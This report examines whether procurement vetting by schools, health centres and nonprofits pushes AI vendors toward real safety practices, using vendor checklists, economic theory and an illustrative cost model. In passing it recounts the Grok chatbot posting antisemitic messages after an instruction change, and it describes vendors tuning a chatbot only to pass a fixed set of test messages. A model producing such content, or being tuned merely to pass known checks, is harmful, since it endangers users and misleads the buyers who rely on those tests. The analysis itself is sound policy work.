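# Can vetting by schools, hospitals and small organisations discipline AI vendors' safety practices?

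## Who vets AI vendors, and with what documents

Vendor vetting, also called due diligence, is the checks an organisation makes on a supplier before it signs a contract and while the contract runs. Schools, hospitals, nonprofits and small firms have long vetted the companies that run their payroll or store their records, and they now also vet companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them have no AI specialist. In this report, an institutional buyer, or simply a buyer, is an organisation that has to decide whether to trust an AI product that nobody on its staff could build or take apart.

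People disagree about what these checks achieve. They could create market discipline, in which buyers reward careful vendors and refuse careless ones, giving vendors a reason to change their practices. If vendors only produce better paperwork, the checks lead to compliance theater, in which documents and procedures make vendors look safe without changing what they do.

### One purchase, from first contact to renewal

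Suppose a school district with 1,500 pupils and two IT staff wants a chatbot that tutors children in algebra. That staffing is ordinary for a district of its size. In the Consortium for School Networking's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey of 607 technology leaders, 78% of districts with fewer than 1,750 pupils had one to three IT staff.

The company that sells the chatbot is an application vendor. It wrote the lesson screens, some filters and a set of standing instructions, and it sends each pupil's message to a model that a developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trained and runs. The district pays the application vendor, which pays the developer, and the district has no contract with the developer. "Vendor" means whoever sells to the buyer, which is sometimes the developer itself. For example, a district that turns on Gemini in Google's office software is buying from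 the company that trained the model.

Each organisation down this chain knows less about the model than the one above it. The developer knows what went into the training data, how the model did on internal tests and how often its safeguards fail. The application vendor knows its own instructions, filters and chat logs, but it usually knows only as much about the model as the developer tells customers and its own testing shows. The district sees the product that pupils use and any documents the vendor provides. So if the district asks the vendor a question about the model, the vendor can normally do no more than forward the developer's public answer.

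A teacher can sign up for a free version without involving the district office. CoSN found that 86% of districts have some approval process for free tools; 65% require a review by IT and 61% keep a list of approved apps. One respondent pointed out that a process only helps when people use it. If the teacher does tell the IT office, a salesperson may then give a demonstration.

District staff now work through a checklist that covers points such as what need the tool meets and whether pupils with poor internet at home can use it. The district also sends the vendor a questionnaire to answer about itself. The vendor returns some written answers and a link to its trust center, a web page that gathers its certificates, policies and audit reports for customers. These include a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's controls over its systems meet set criteria.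 The accountant has usually examined the tutoring company, not the developer of the model.

The model's developer publishes a separate document on its website, the system card, which describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and known faults. The card covers the model in general, not its use as an algebra tutor for twelve-year-olds. The district can find it only if it knows which model the product runs on.

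A data agreement and a main contract bind the vendor. The data agreement sets out what the vendor may do with personal information. A school's agreement has to comply with FERPA, the federal law on student records, while a health clinic signs a "business associate agreement" under HIPAA, the law on medical privacy. The data agreement often comes with a list of subprocessors, the other companies that will handle the data, and this may be the only page in the file that names the AI developer. The main contract fixes the price, the term and the vendor's promises. *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, recommends that states supply districts with standard clauses that bar training models on student data without parental consent, set deadlines for reporting a breach, give a right to an independent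 audit, and require deletion of the data when the contract ends. Without such help, according to the memo, thousands of districts negotiate alone and some accept the vendor's own terms.

*AI Vendor Evaluation & Responsible Adoption* (2026), a training session that the Community Health Care Association of New York State (CHCANYS) ran for clinics, recommends taking only 45 to 60 days from first demonstration to final selection. The technical review falls in weeks five and six, along with planning the pilot and calling the vendor's other customers.

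A year later the contract comes up for renewal. By then the developer may have replaced the model, the accountant's report covers a period that has passed, and the questionnaire answers may describe an older product. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that every authorisation lapse after three years unless the district can show that the tool is accurate and useful. But clinics can also get AI through updates to software they already pay for, which do not require anyone to send out a questionnaire. In CHCANYS's *AI Webinar Series Module #3*, a health centre describes piloting Abridge, a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, then adopting Copilot under its existing Microsoft 365 licence and, most recently, the AI tools inside its Epic records system.

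### Four layers of safety practices

Safety practices are what a vendor does to prevent harm. They fall into four layers, and a vendor can be good at one and poor at another.

The first layer of vetting is **data security and privacy**, which covers who can access the data, what the vendor uses it for and how well the vendor protects it. The Federation of American Scientists cites the Los Angeles school district, which contracted with an education-technology startup that later misused student data and put sensitive information at risk.

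**Layer 2: whether the product works and avoids harming its users.** This layer covers accuracy, bias and fitness for the people who will use the product. The same memo gives an example from Baltimore County, where an AI security camera system in a school mistook a bag of chips for a firearm. A false alert like this can bring armed police to a school, even though no data leaked and nobody attacked the system.

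**Layer 3 is the safeguards on the model's behaviour**, which are the training, filters and instructions that keep a model from producing abuse or dangerous advice, including when a user tries to trick it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X for about sixteen hours. xAI apologised and blamed a change in the bot's instructions, not the underlying model. An application vendor also writes instructions, so it could cause a similar failure even if the underlying model is sound.

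**Layer 4** is the developer's handling of severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a large cyberattack, or escaping human control. Developers can test for such abilities before release, guard the model against theft and follow rules about when not to release it. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its model card, a short form of system card, only in April, although it had signed an international pledge in 2024 to be open about how it assesses severe risks. Nobody has traced any injury to the delay. Failures in this layer have so far mostly been skipped or late steps whose consequences are hard to see.

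The application vendor mostly controls the first two layers, although pupils' messages pass through the developer's systems. The vendor and the developer share control of the third. Only the developer controls the fourth, and it is the one company in the supply chain that has no contract with the district.

### What current checklists ask

Schools and clinics rarely write their own questions, because associations write them. The Southern Regional Education Board (SREB), which advises southern US states on schooling, issued a toolkit in February 2025. SREB's *AI Tool Procurement, Implementation and Evaluation* contains 29 questions for vendors, along with longer lists for the district's own team. For clinics there is CHCANYS's *AI Vendor Vetting*, with 33 questions, which CHCANYS calls "a knowledge guide, not a checklist". Sorted by layer, the questions come out like this:

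| What the question concerns | SREB (schools) | CHCANYS (clinics) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: data security and privacy | 6 | 6 |
| Layer 2: works, and avoids harming users | 14 | 9 |
| Layer 3: safeguards on the model's behaviour | 0 | 4 |
| Layer 4: developer's handling of severe risks | 0 | 0 |
| Fit, support, liability and general matters | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 29 | 33 |

Sorting the questions takes some judgment, and another reader might move three or four of them between rows. The zeros in the fourth row would stay, because none of the 62 questions is about dangerous capabilities, model theft or a developer's rules for release.

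The SREB list covers layer 2 well, with questions on bias in the training data, evidence from pilot programs, and whether the design encourages children to use the tool longer than is good for them. The closest it comes to layer 3 is a question about human oversight of AI-generated content. That is a serious gap for a tutoring chatbot. A district could ask the vendor all 29 questions and still not learn what the chatbot does when a pupil writes about suicide, or how easily a fourteen-year-old can get it to break its rules.

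CHCANYS goes further, with a list that includes the product's known limitations and "unexpected behaviors", how to shut a system down or roll it back if it causes harm, and the vendor's process for identifying AI safety incidents. It also asks whether the vendor can supply an "AI Bill of Materials" listing model components, training data sources and outside dependencies. A good answer would tell the clinic whose model it is buying. SREB asks what kind of model it is and gives "open source large or small language" as an example answer, so a vendor could answer fully without naming the developer.

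Other guides are similar. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed state checklist for high-risk school systems covers purpose, accuracy, discrimination, human oversight and data governance, and ends with a declaration of whether the product is safe enough for schools. *Don't Sign an AI Contract for Your District Without Asking These Questions* (Noguera and Irfan, 2026) groups its questions under learning and cognition, teaching, equity and access, and vendor accountability. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask*, written for public agencies, does reach layer 3. It includes questions about misuse and "adversarial robustness", meaning how well a system withstands deliberate attempts to break it. But the Partnership considers its questions most relevant to custom-built systems. For off-the-shelf AI, such as the algebra tutor, it expects procurement to deal mostly with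 licensing and access.

The weights on a scorecard matter as much as the wording of the questions. The CHCANYS training session gave clinics a scorecard with nine lines. Clinical value carries 20 points out of 100, workflow fit 15, security and compliance 15, and revenue impact 10. No line is specifically for safeguards on the model. Staff rate each line from 1 ("unacceptable") to 5 and multiply by the weight, for a maximum of 500, and clinics are advised to proceed at 425 or more. A product rated "unacceptable" on security and 5 on everything else would score 440, which is above that threshold, although any sensible clinic would still stop there.

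Severe risks do come up once, indirectly. CHCANYS's *AI Governance & Organizational Readiness* (2026), an earlier session in the same series, cites New York's RAISE Act, a law on transparency and incident reporting by AI developers, and advises clinics to use their contracts to require vendors to notify them promptly of incidents. Clinics would then learn of failures after they happened, but not what precautions the developer had taken beforehand.

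### How many buyers use AI, and how many can check it

In CoSN's survey of US school districts, taken between January and March 2026, 88% had at least one AI initiative under way. Staff training was the most common kind, but 53% were bringing in AI office software for teachers, 41% had AI platforms for teaching and learning, and 38% used AI tools that monitor student safety. About 55% required vendors to supply at least some information on the safety of their products.

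In CoSN's emailed survey, 65% of districts lacked the staff they need for cybersecurity, which is the skill required for layer 1. Layers 2 and 3 require other skills that are probably scarcer. CoSN did not measure how many districts have someone who can vet an AI product, so this is the closest figure. Districts with an active technology leader are likely to be over-represented in an emailed survey, so the actual shortage may be somewhat worse.

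Community health centres treat patients regardless of ability to pay. Nearly 1,400 of them served 32.7 million patients in 2025, according to KFF's *Community Health Center Patients, Financing, and Services* (2026). *Health Information Technology and Data Needs Assessment* (Hurlbert and Flowers, 2025) reports a survey of these centres for their national association, NACHC. The survey is ageing, since it dates from the summer of 2024, and 23% of centres responded. Only 19% of respondents used generative AI then, and another 33% planned to within a year. Just 32% agreed that they had the resources to evaluate machine-learning or predictive models, including 4% who agreed strongly. For 67%, it was a challenge that vendors do not provide the information they need to decide about these tools, though most of those called it a minor one. The median centre had about two IT staff in 2023.

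AI use has surely grown since. DataSpring's *2025 CAQH Index Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* reports that 25% of US health-care providers use AI, with 22% of smaller practices and 34% of large ones doing so. There is less evidence that capacity has grown too. NACHC's *AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), a submission to the federal government, reports that cost, compliance and staff adoption are significant barriers for some health centres, and that there is strong demand for implementation guidance and technical support.

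Nonprofits seem to be in a similar position, though the evidence is thinner. *Responsible AI readiness in a humanitarian and development ecosystem* reports a survey answered by 83 people. Of these, 89% said a lack of staff skills was a medium or major barrier to using AI. 18% said their organisation had independent ethics review for AI projects, and nearly half did not know whether it did.

Some of the help available to health centres comes from interested parties. NACHC runs its survey of health centres' AI use and its training on the subject in partnership with eClinicalWorks, which sells records software to clinics (Healthcare Innovation, *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers*). State associations also help. Iowa's primary care association, for example, provides training, technical assistance and shared services to a network of 14 health centres (CHAI,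 *Member Spotlight*, 2026).

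## The argument that buyers can discipline vendors

Market discipline can improve a particular safety practice only if six things are true:

1. The questions reach the practice that matters.
2. The vendor's answers are true.
3. The buyer can tell a good answer from a bad one.
4. The buyer acts on the difference, by choosing another vendor or holding out for a fix.
5. The sales at stake are worth more to the vendor than the cost of improving.
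6. The vendor improves the practice itself and doesn't stop at the paperwork.

Suppose the practice in question is testing how the algebra tutor replies to a pupil who writes about suicide, which the vendor ought to repeat whenever the developer changes the model. A district that uses SREB's 29 questions never asks about this, so the argument fails at premise 1. If the district adds its own question, the vendor might reply, "We test our safeguards regularly," which may mean only that somebody tried ten messages last spring. The two people in the IT office would then have to realise that ten messages sent to an older model are not enough. If they do, they still have to persuade a superintendent who likes the product and wants it running by September. If the district does walk away, the vendor has lost one customer, and it may decide that the easiest response is to write a longer answer next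 time.

The argument doesn't require any buyer to leave. A vendor that expects to lose buyers over a fault will fix it first, and an outsider would then see no buyer refusing to sign. So a lack of refusals doesn't show that vetting has failed. But a vendor may also improve because of a new law, a lawsuit or an engineer who cares about the problem, so improvement alone doesn't show that vetting has worked.

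### When buyers cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives a reason to doubt premises 3 and 5. It describes a used-car market where owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't. In Akerlof's example, the quality of the cars runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can see only the price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. A buyer values that car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

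AI vendors are in a similar position. A vendor that pays for thorough testing has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and it can't charge more to districts that can't see the testing. Unlike Akerlof's car owners, who could only keep their good cars off the market, a software vendor can stop testing and stay in the market. Akerlof also explains why a vendor would be reluctant to improve alone. When buyers judge by the average, most of the reward for better quality goes to sellers as a group rather than to the one that improved.

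Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing as ways that markets counter this problem. A brand name helps partly because buyers can retaliate by buying less next time, but they first have to find out that the product was bad. A driver usually learns within months that a car is a lemon, while a district could use the tutor for years without learning whether anyone tested it on messages about suicide. Few pupils write such messages, and those who do may not tell an adult how the tutor replied.

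*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates search goods such as clothes, which people can inspect before buying, from experience goods such as wine, which people can judge after drinking it. The buyer of a credence good may be unable to judge its quality even afterwards. After a car repair, for example, the owner may never know whether the car needed it. The algebra tutor has features of all three. The district can see its price and its screens before buying. Teachers will notice within a term if it gets the algebra wrong. Data security, replies to a child in crisis and the developer's handling of severe risks mostly stay hidden until something goes wrong.

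### When a document carries information

A buyer who can't see quality may still be able to learn about it from something the seller does. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this is possible in a job market where applicants know how productive they are and employers don't. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Schooling doesn't change what they are worth, but the more productive workers need half as much money and effort to get the same amount of schooling.

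Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. That schooling costs a less productive worker 1.5, leaving 0.5, which is worse than taking the wage of 1. It costs a more productive worker 0.75, leaving 1.25, which is better. So only the more productive workers go to school, and employers can tell the two groups apart. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 units of schooling works. If schooling cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

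Most vetting documents fail Spence's condition. A written AI safety policy costs about the same whether or not the vendor follows it, and so does a well-drafted set of questionnaire answers. Other requests come closer. If a district asks for the dated results of the last ten test runs, a vendor that runs tests can send them in a few minutes, while one that doesn't has to start testing or forge them. Promising to refund the year's fee if the chatbot gives a pupil instructions for self-harm is less risky for a vendor that has tested than for one that hasn't. This suggests that buyers should focus less on the number of questions they ask and more on how hard a good answer would be to fake.

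Spence's model also depends on feedback. Employers eventually see how productive their workers are, and they change what they pay if schooling stops being a good guide. Where quality stays hidden, a useless signal can persist for a long time because nothing discredits it.

### Paperwork without deceit

Akerlof and Spence both assume that buyers want information. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, give a reason buyers might go on demanding documents that tell them very little. They argue that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them, and adopting them brings legitimacy and avoids the appearance of negligence. For instance, a company may attach an econometric analysis that nobody reads to its plans, because investors expect to see one.

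The expected procedures often don't fit the work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations cope by decoupling, which means they keep the formal structure on display but let daily work depart from it. They also inspect as little as possible and make inspection ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and government bodies cooperate by taking the credentials at face value. Organisations in the same industry therefore look alike on paper while their practices differ a good deal. Meyer and Rowan describe the resulting confidence as "in no way fraudulent", since the people involved mostly believe in what they are doing.

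This fits both sides of the tutor sale, and each gets what it needs without lying. The vendor appoints a head of responsible AI and adopts a template policy, but its engineers release updates as they did before. The district sends out its questionnaire and files the answers, partly because a parent or a court may ask whether it checked.

Meyer and Rowan don't expect decoupling everywhere. Where customers can easily judge what an organisation produces, markets tend to develop in which success depends on efficiency, so decoupling should be worst in the parts of a product that buyers can't judge. They also think ceremony can do some good, because people who publicly commit to a procedure often work behind the scenes to make things turn out well. A vendor might write a testing policy only to satisfy districts, then hire a tester who takes it seriously. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't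 show how often this happens.

### What counts as compliance theater

With decoupling in mind, compliance theater can have a fairly exact definition. A document or procedure is compliance theater, with respect to a particular safety practice, when three things hold:

- The vendor produces it to satisfy people who check.
- It leads those people to think the practice is better than it is.
- The practice is no better than it would have been without it.

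The definition does not depend on intent, so a vendor can engage in theater while sincerely believing in its own policy. It also applies to one practice at a time. A SOC 2 report may accompany real improvements in controlling who can open pupils' records, but the same report is theater if a salesperson uses it to reassure a district about what the chatbot tells children.

Three other things look similar to the buyer. The vendor may state something it knows to be false, which is fraud. It may disclose a weakness honestly and nothing changes, in which case the disclosure may be useless to the district but hasn't misled anyone. And sometimes the paperwork does improve the practice, but only slightly.

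| | Are the statements true? | Do they mislead the buyer? | Does the practice improve? | Signs an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance theater | Usually | Yes | No | Policies with few dates or results; near-identical wording from rival vendors; the same staff, budget and release schedule as before; no example of a check that delayed a release |
| Fraud | No | Yes | Usually not | A specific claim that internal records contradict, such as a test that never took place |
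| Honest but useless disclosure | Yes | No | No | Plain admissions of gaps; buyers sign anyway; the same gaps a year later |
| Weak but real effect | Mostly | Perhaps a little | Yes, a little | A dated change soon after buyers began asking, such as a new test or a new hire, usually limited to what they asked about |

Fraud is the easiest of these to prove, because one document can be enough. Theater is much harder to tell apart from a weak effect, because the difference depends on what the vendor would have done if nobody had asked. An observer can test for this indirectly by comparing the practices buyers ask about with those they ignore at the same vendor. If only the practices they ask about have improved, the questions probably had some effect. If only the vendor's descriptions have improved, it looks like theater. This comparison needs internal records, which a school district will almost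 never see.

Honest disclosure can also be valuable to others even when a district has no use for it. A developer that admits its model fails a certain test may not lose any schools as customers, but a journalist or a rival's engineer may use the admission.

### The informed minority

All of this may be too much to ask of ordinary buyers. Most people who buy a tumble dryer don't compare shops, and most of them still pay a fair price. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) argued in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* that uninformed buyers need not be a problem if there are enough informed buyers for sellers to compete over, because the sellers will then offer everybody the same good deal.

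In Schwartz and Wilde's dryer example, each dryer costs a shop $200 to buy in and handle, the competitive price is $400, and the most that any customer would pay is $500. A shop that raises its price to $500 makes $300 on each sale instead of $200, but it loses every customer who compares prices. It comes out ahead only if it keeps more than two thirds of its customers, so once a third of them compare, raising the price doesn't increase its profit. The surveys they cited found that about 35% of people buying major appliances, and in one case more, visited at least two shops. The other two thirds get the competitive price without comparing.

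If the same thing happened with AI products, most of the reasons for pessimism above would matter much less. A few hospital systems and large districts with real expertise could protect every small clinic and rural school. A market that seems stuck can also change quickly once sellers start to compete. Schwartz and Wilde point to car warranties, which were written in fine print and legal jargon in the late 1950s but became a major selling point in the 1960s without the state requiring it.

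The argument depends on every buyer getting the same product on the same terms. Schwartz and Wilde explain why a shop can't easily cheat. Suppose a shop has 100 customers, half of whom can recognise a well-made widget. It stocks 50 good widgets and 50 bad ones, hoping the experts will take the good ones. But the other customers choose at random and pick good widgets half the time, so the shop needs 75 good ones. If it stocks 75, the random choosers take even more of them. Because the shop can't tell the experts from the other customers, it keeps running short and has to keep raising the share of good widgets.

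An AI vendor doesn't have this problem, because a buyer who sends a probing questionnaire identifies itself as informed. The vendor can switch on stricter settings for that customer or offer it a better data agreement, as vendors may do for large customers who negotiate their own terms, without changing anything for other customers. Schwartz and Wilde say that their analysis doesn't apply to individually negotiated sales, where a seller has time to assess the customer.

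How far this matters depends on the practice. The vendor can easily vary a contract clause from one customer to the next, but it is much harder to vary the testing of a model that all the customers share. If the vendor tests the tutor properly for one demanding district, every other district on the same version benefits. So the informed minority argument is stronger for model safeguards and for the developer's handling of severe risks than for privacy terms. But the schools' and clinics' checklists mostly leave out those two layers.

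Four other conditions are also hard to meet:

- **Informed buyers have to want what the others need.** A hospital system may care most about patient records, while a school needs a chatbot that is safe for twelve-year-olds. Pressure from the hospital does little for the school.
- **They have to look at safety as well as price.** Schwartz and Wilde accept that a market can be competitive on price while an unfair term sits unnoticed in the fine print, because reading terms takes more effort than comparing prices.
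- **Quality has to be visible at some point.** They note that none of the models they draw on covers credence qualities, and many of the safety practices in question are of that kind.
- **The experts have to exist.** Schwartz and Wilde worried less about business markets because many firms employ specialist buyers. Few small districts or health centres do.

In *Not My Brother's Keeper*, Cruz and Hinck (1996) formally modelled the informed minority and concluded that the idea is plausible in theory but unreliable in practice. They argued that market incentives make a large informed minority very unlikely, and that even if one existed, differences among consumers and products would stop it from protecting everyone.

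The best direct test comes from software licences. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did read only a small part of it. In an earlier version of the study, Bakos and colleagues (2009) estimated that sellers would do better to lose every customer who read the licence than to add one term in the buyer's favour, a promise of maintenance and support. That would probably remain true with ten or even a hundred times as many readers.

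A school district has more money at stake than a person buying software for a home computer, and often a procurement rule that requires somebody to open the documents. So the figure of one or two in 1,000 probably understates the share of institutional buyers who look at them. The comparison of costs is more useful because it addresses the question a vendor would ask. Bakos and colleagues also caution that sellers may still behave well to protect their reputations, a possibility their study didn't test.

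### The vendor's choice in numbers

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. A vendor has 1,000 buyers that each pay $20,000 a year, so its annual revenue is $20 million. Proper testing of its chatbot costs $2 million a year, including the write-up. Good paperwork without the testing costs $100,000. Doing only the paperwork therefore saves the vendor $1.9 million a year, and the question is whether it would lose more than that in sales.

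The loss each year is:

number of buyers × share who ask × share of those who spot the fault × share of those who leave × price

Suppose half the buyers ask about testing, a tenth of those notice that the answer is hollow, and half of those leave. Then 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 25 buyers leave, and the vendor loses $500,000. The vendor is still $1.4 million better off with paperwork, and 95 buyers would have to leave to cancel out the saving.

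Suppose that 400 of the buyers stop vetting for themselves and rely on one shared expert body. It spots the fault with a probability of 0.8, and 80% of the 400 follow its advice. The expected number of departures is 400 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 256, and the expected loss is $5.12 million. That is well above the vendor's cost of improving, even though the other 600 buyers have done nothing. If the vendor tests the same product for everyone, those 600 benefit too.

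The next table changes the assumptions, starting from the case where buyers vet alone:

| Assumption | Buyers who leave | Yearly loss | Saving from paperwork alone | Does improving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25 | $0.5 million | $1.9 million | No |
| Every buyer asks | 50 | $1 million | $1.9 million | No |
| Every buyer that spots the fault leaves | 50 | $1 million | $1.9 million | No |
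| Both of the above | 100 | $2 million | $1.9 million | Just |
| Four in ten of those who ask spot the fault | 100 | $2 million | $1.9 million | Just |
| Paperwork costs $500,000 | 25 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | No |
| Proper testing costs $500,000 | 25 | $0.5 million | $0.4 million | Just |
| Expert body for 400 buyers | 256 | $5.12 million | $1.9 million | Yes |
| Expert body, but only a quarter follow its advice | 80 | $1.6 million | $1.9 million | No |

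The share of buyers who can spot the fault matters most because it has the most room to grow. The shares multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the vendor's loss. Half the buyers already ask, so getting everyone to ask could only double the loss, as could getting everyone who spots the fault to leave. Detection could rise tenfold. Campaigns to get more schools to send out questionnaires therefore have less potential than efforts to help schools judge the answers, at least while few schools can do so.

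The cost of the real practice also matters a great deal, and buyers have a better chance of getting cheap fixes, such as logging who opens a file, than expensive ones. Making paperwork more burdensome has little effect, since the vendor would still choose it over the real practice even if the documents cost five times as much.

The expert body does well because it is better at detection and moves many buyers at once. With the same skill and loyalty, it would need only 149 buyers to make improvement worthwhile. It can also afford checks that no single buyer could. If a proper test of the chatbot costs $50,000, no district would commission one for a $20,000 product, but 400 districts could share it for $125 each. State associations like Iowa's already share some services among health centres. But expert advice has little force if most members ignore it, as the last row of the table shows.

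The model leaves out some things that would weaken buyers' influence and others that would strengthen it. It counts lost revenue, but the vendor cares about lost profit. If serving a district costs half its fee, the losses in the table fall by half. The expert body's threat would still work, since it only requires the vendor to keep more than about 37 cents of each dollar as profit, but the rows marked "Just" would all change to "No". The model also covers only one year. If 25 buyers leave every year and each would otherwise have stayed for four, the vendor soon has 100 fewer customers at any one time, which costs it $2 million a year. A patient vendor might then improve even if vetting is weak. But if its rivals have the same fault, it will also gain buyers who left them, which will reduce its losses.

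Premise 6 matters because the vendor may also have a third option. If the expert body always uses the same 200 test messages, the vendor could spend $400,000 a year tuning the chatbot to handle those messages well and do no other testing. If the tuned product always passes, the vendor will choose this over spending $2 million on proper testing, and the body's vetting will have secured good replies only to those 200 messages. If the body changes its messages each time, some tuned products will fail. With 400 members and 80% following the body's advice, a failure costs the vendor $6.4 million, so the body only has to catch a tuned product more than one time in four to make proper testing cheaper for the vendor.

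## What vendors' own answers to questionnaires are worth

Premise 2 is that the vendor's answers are true, and most buyers have to take this on trust. If the tutoring company ticks "yes" next to a question about encryption, nobody from the district visits its offices to check. Banks, cloud customers and universities have relied on such answers for up to twenty years, so there is some evidence on how much a buyer can learn from them.

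### From bank inspections to standard forms

When companies began outsourcing work, each wrote its own security questionnaire and sent it to all its suppliers. Shared Assessments, an industry body that grew out of American banking, describes this as slow and costly for both sides, because suppliers had to answer many inconsistent forms and host inspectors. In 2005 a group representing six major banks and the four biggest accounting firms met to share the cost of the inspections. The banks included Citigroup, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase (Vaas, 2006, *Big Banks Ally for Data Security Program*). The inspections were intended for telecommunications companies and firms that hosted data, such as IBM.

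The group drafted a procedure for inspecting a supplier on its own premises. Many of the questions they wanted to ask didn't fit, so they put those in what Shared Assessments calls a "parking lot". These grew into the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, which is still one of the main standard forms. The banks planned to use the questionnaire together with the inspection, but a school or clinic today usually has only the questionnaire.

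The second version of the form came out in July 2006, and Rasmussen (2006), in *Financial Institution Shared Assessments Program (FISAP)*, forwarded the announcement to a security mailing list. The new form was a spreadsheet of closed-ended questions, which were meant to be easier for the supplier to complete and for the bank to analyse. They probably were, but the bank can't learn from a "yes" how well the supplier does the thing in question.

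Cloud computing made inspections even less practical, since one provider might have thousands of customers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrote a yes/no form for cloud providers called the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), which had reached version 1.1 by 2011. Universities started on their own form in 2016 because their IT staff kept asking every vendor the same questions. Campus Technology's *Toolkit Streamlines Vendor Security Screening Process* (2020) gives examples such as "Who do you share our data with? Where do you store the data?" EDUCAUSE, the association for university technology staff, ran the working group that produced the form, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT).

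### The standard forms in 2026

| Form | Written for | Version | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Banks at first, now any industry | 2026 edition (September 2025) | 21 subject areas, one of them AI | $7,000 a year |
| CAIQ | Cloud customers | 4.1 (January 2026) | 207 controls | Free |
| AI-CAIQ | Buyers and sellers of AI systems | 1.1 (June 2026) | 320 questions on 247 controls | Free |
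| HECVAT | Universities | 4.1.6 (2026) | 321 questions | Free to universities and their vendors |

According to ComplyDog's *What is a SIG questionnaire*, the full SIG library has 1,855 questions, from which each buyer picks a set. The licence fee listed in Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* is more than a third of the $20,000 that each buyer paid in the example above, so few small districts would buy a licence to vet one chatbot. HECVAT is free only within higher education, and EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* says everyone else must ask for permission.

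All of these bodies have added material on AI. The 2026 SIG refers to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025) says buyers can use the SIG to assess the fairness and transparency of a supplier's AI. HECVAT added AI questions in February 2025. HECVAT Pro's *Large Language Model (LLM) Implementation Plans* paraphrases one of them as asking whether the vendor uses a language model in the product or plans to within a year. This question is useful to universities because an update may add AI to software they already use.

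The Cloud Security Alliance went furthest and wrote a separate form, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). A sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and the vendor also has space to justify its answer and provide evidence. A vendor can truthfully answer yes if somebody opens the policy once a year and changes nothing.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a new group of 13 Model Security controls. They cover the model's integrity, its security while it runs, and protection of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy. Preventing model theft belongs to layer 4, which the SREB and CHCANYS lists leave out. But a developer could probably satisfy all 13 controls and still release a model without testing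 it for dangerous abilities.

The Alliance also sorts its controls by role, separating the company that trains the model from the company that builds an application on it. That partly solves the tutoring company's problem of having to answer for a model it didn't make.

Standard forms help small buyers with premise 1, because a committee of specialists can add a good question once and every buyer who uses the form then asks it. Vendors benefit too, since they can send every buyer the same answers, but those answers go out of date. EDUCAUSE closed its public index of completed HECVATs in July 2025 because many of the forms had become outdated, according to its *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education*.

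The Cloud Security Alliance runs a similar public registry, called STAR. OpenAI's entry covers its API and the versions of ChatGPT for businesses and schools. The *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) gives June 2025 as the date of the last update, and the document behind it is OpenAI's self-assessment. A school that looked it up a year later would have read year-old answers to questions written for cloud services in general.

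The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that a vendor reaches Level 1 of the registry by filling in the form itself, with no outside audit, while Level 2 requires an independent assessment. A Level 1 vendor can also have software score its answers and then display a "Valid-AI-ted" badge. The software may well catch vague or incomplete answers, but the vendor earns the badge without any outside auditor looking at its systems. A busy school administrator who sees the badge could easily assume that an auditor had checked them.

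### Specific answers are worth more

Some buyers have moved away from yes/no questions. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) contains 18 open questions, each followed by a weak answer and a strong one. The weak answer to the safety question is that the vendor relies on the underlying model's built-in safety features. In the strong answer, the vendor's staff tried to trick the chatbot into revealing confidential salary data, and the chatbot failed the test two times out of ten. The vendor then changed the chatbot's instructions before release and now checks the logs every week for similar attempts.

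The strong answer is much harder to fake, because a buyer can ask for the ten transcripts. That request meets Spence's condition.

The vendor's answer is still not very good evidence that the chatbot is safe. It doesn't say whether anyone repeated the test after the fix. Even a clean second round of ten attempts would prove little, because a chatbot that fails on one trick in ten would get through all ten about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The vendor would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a chatbot fail at least once. Purdue's committee may include someone who would notice this, but most of the tutoring company's customers have no such person.

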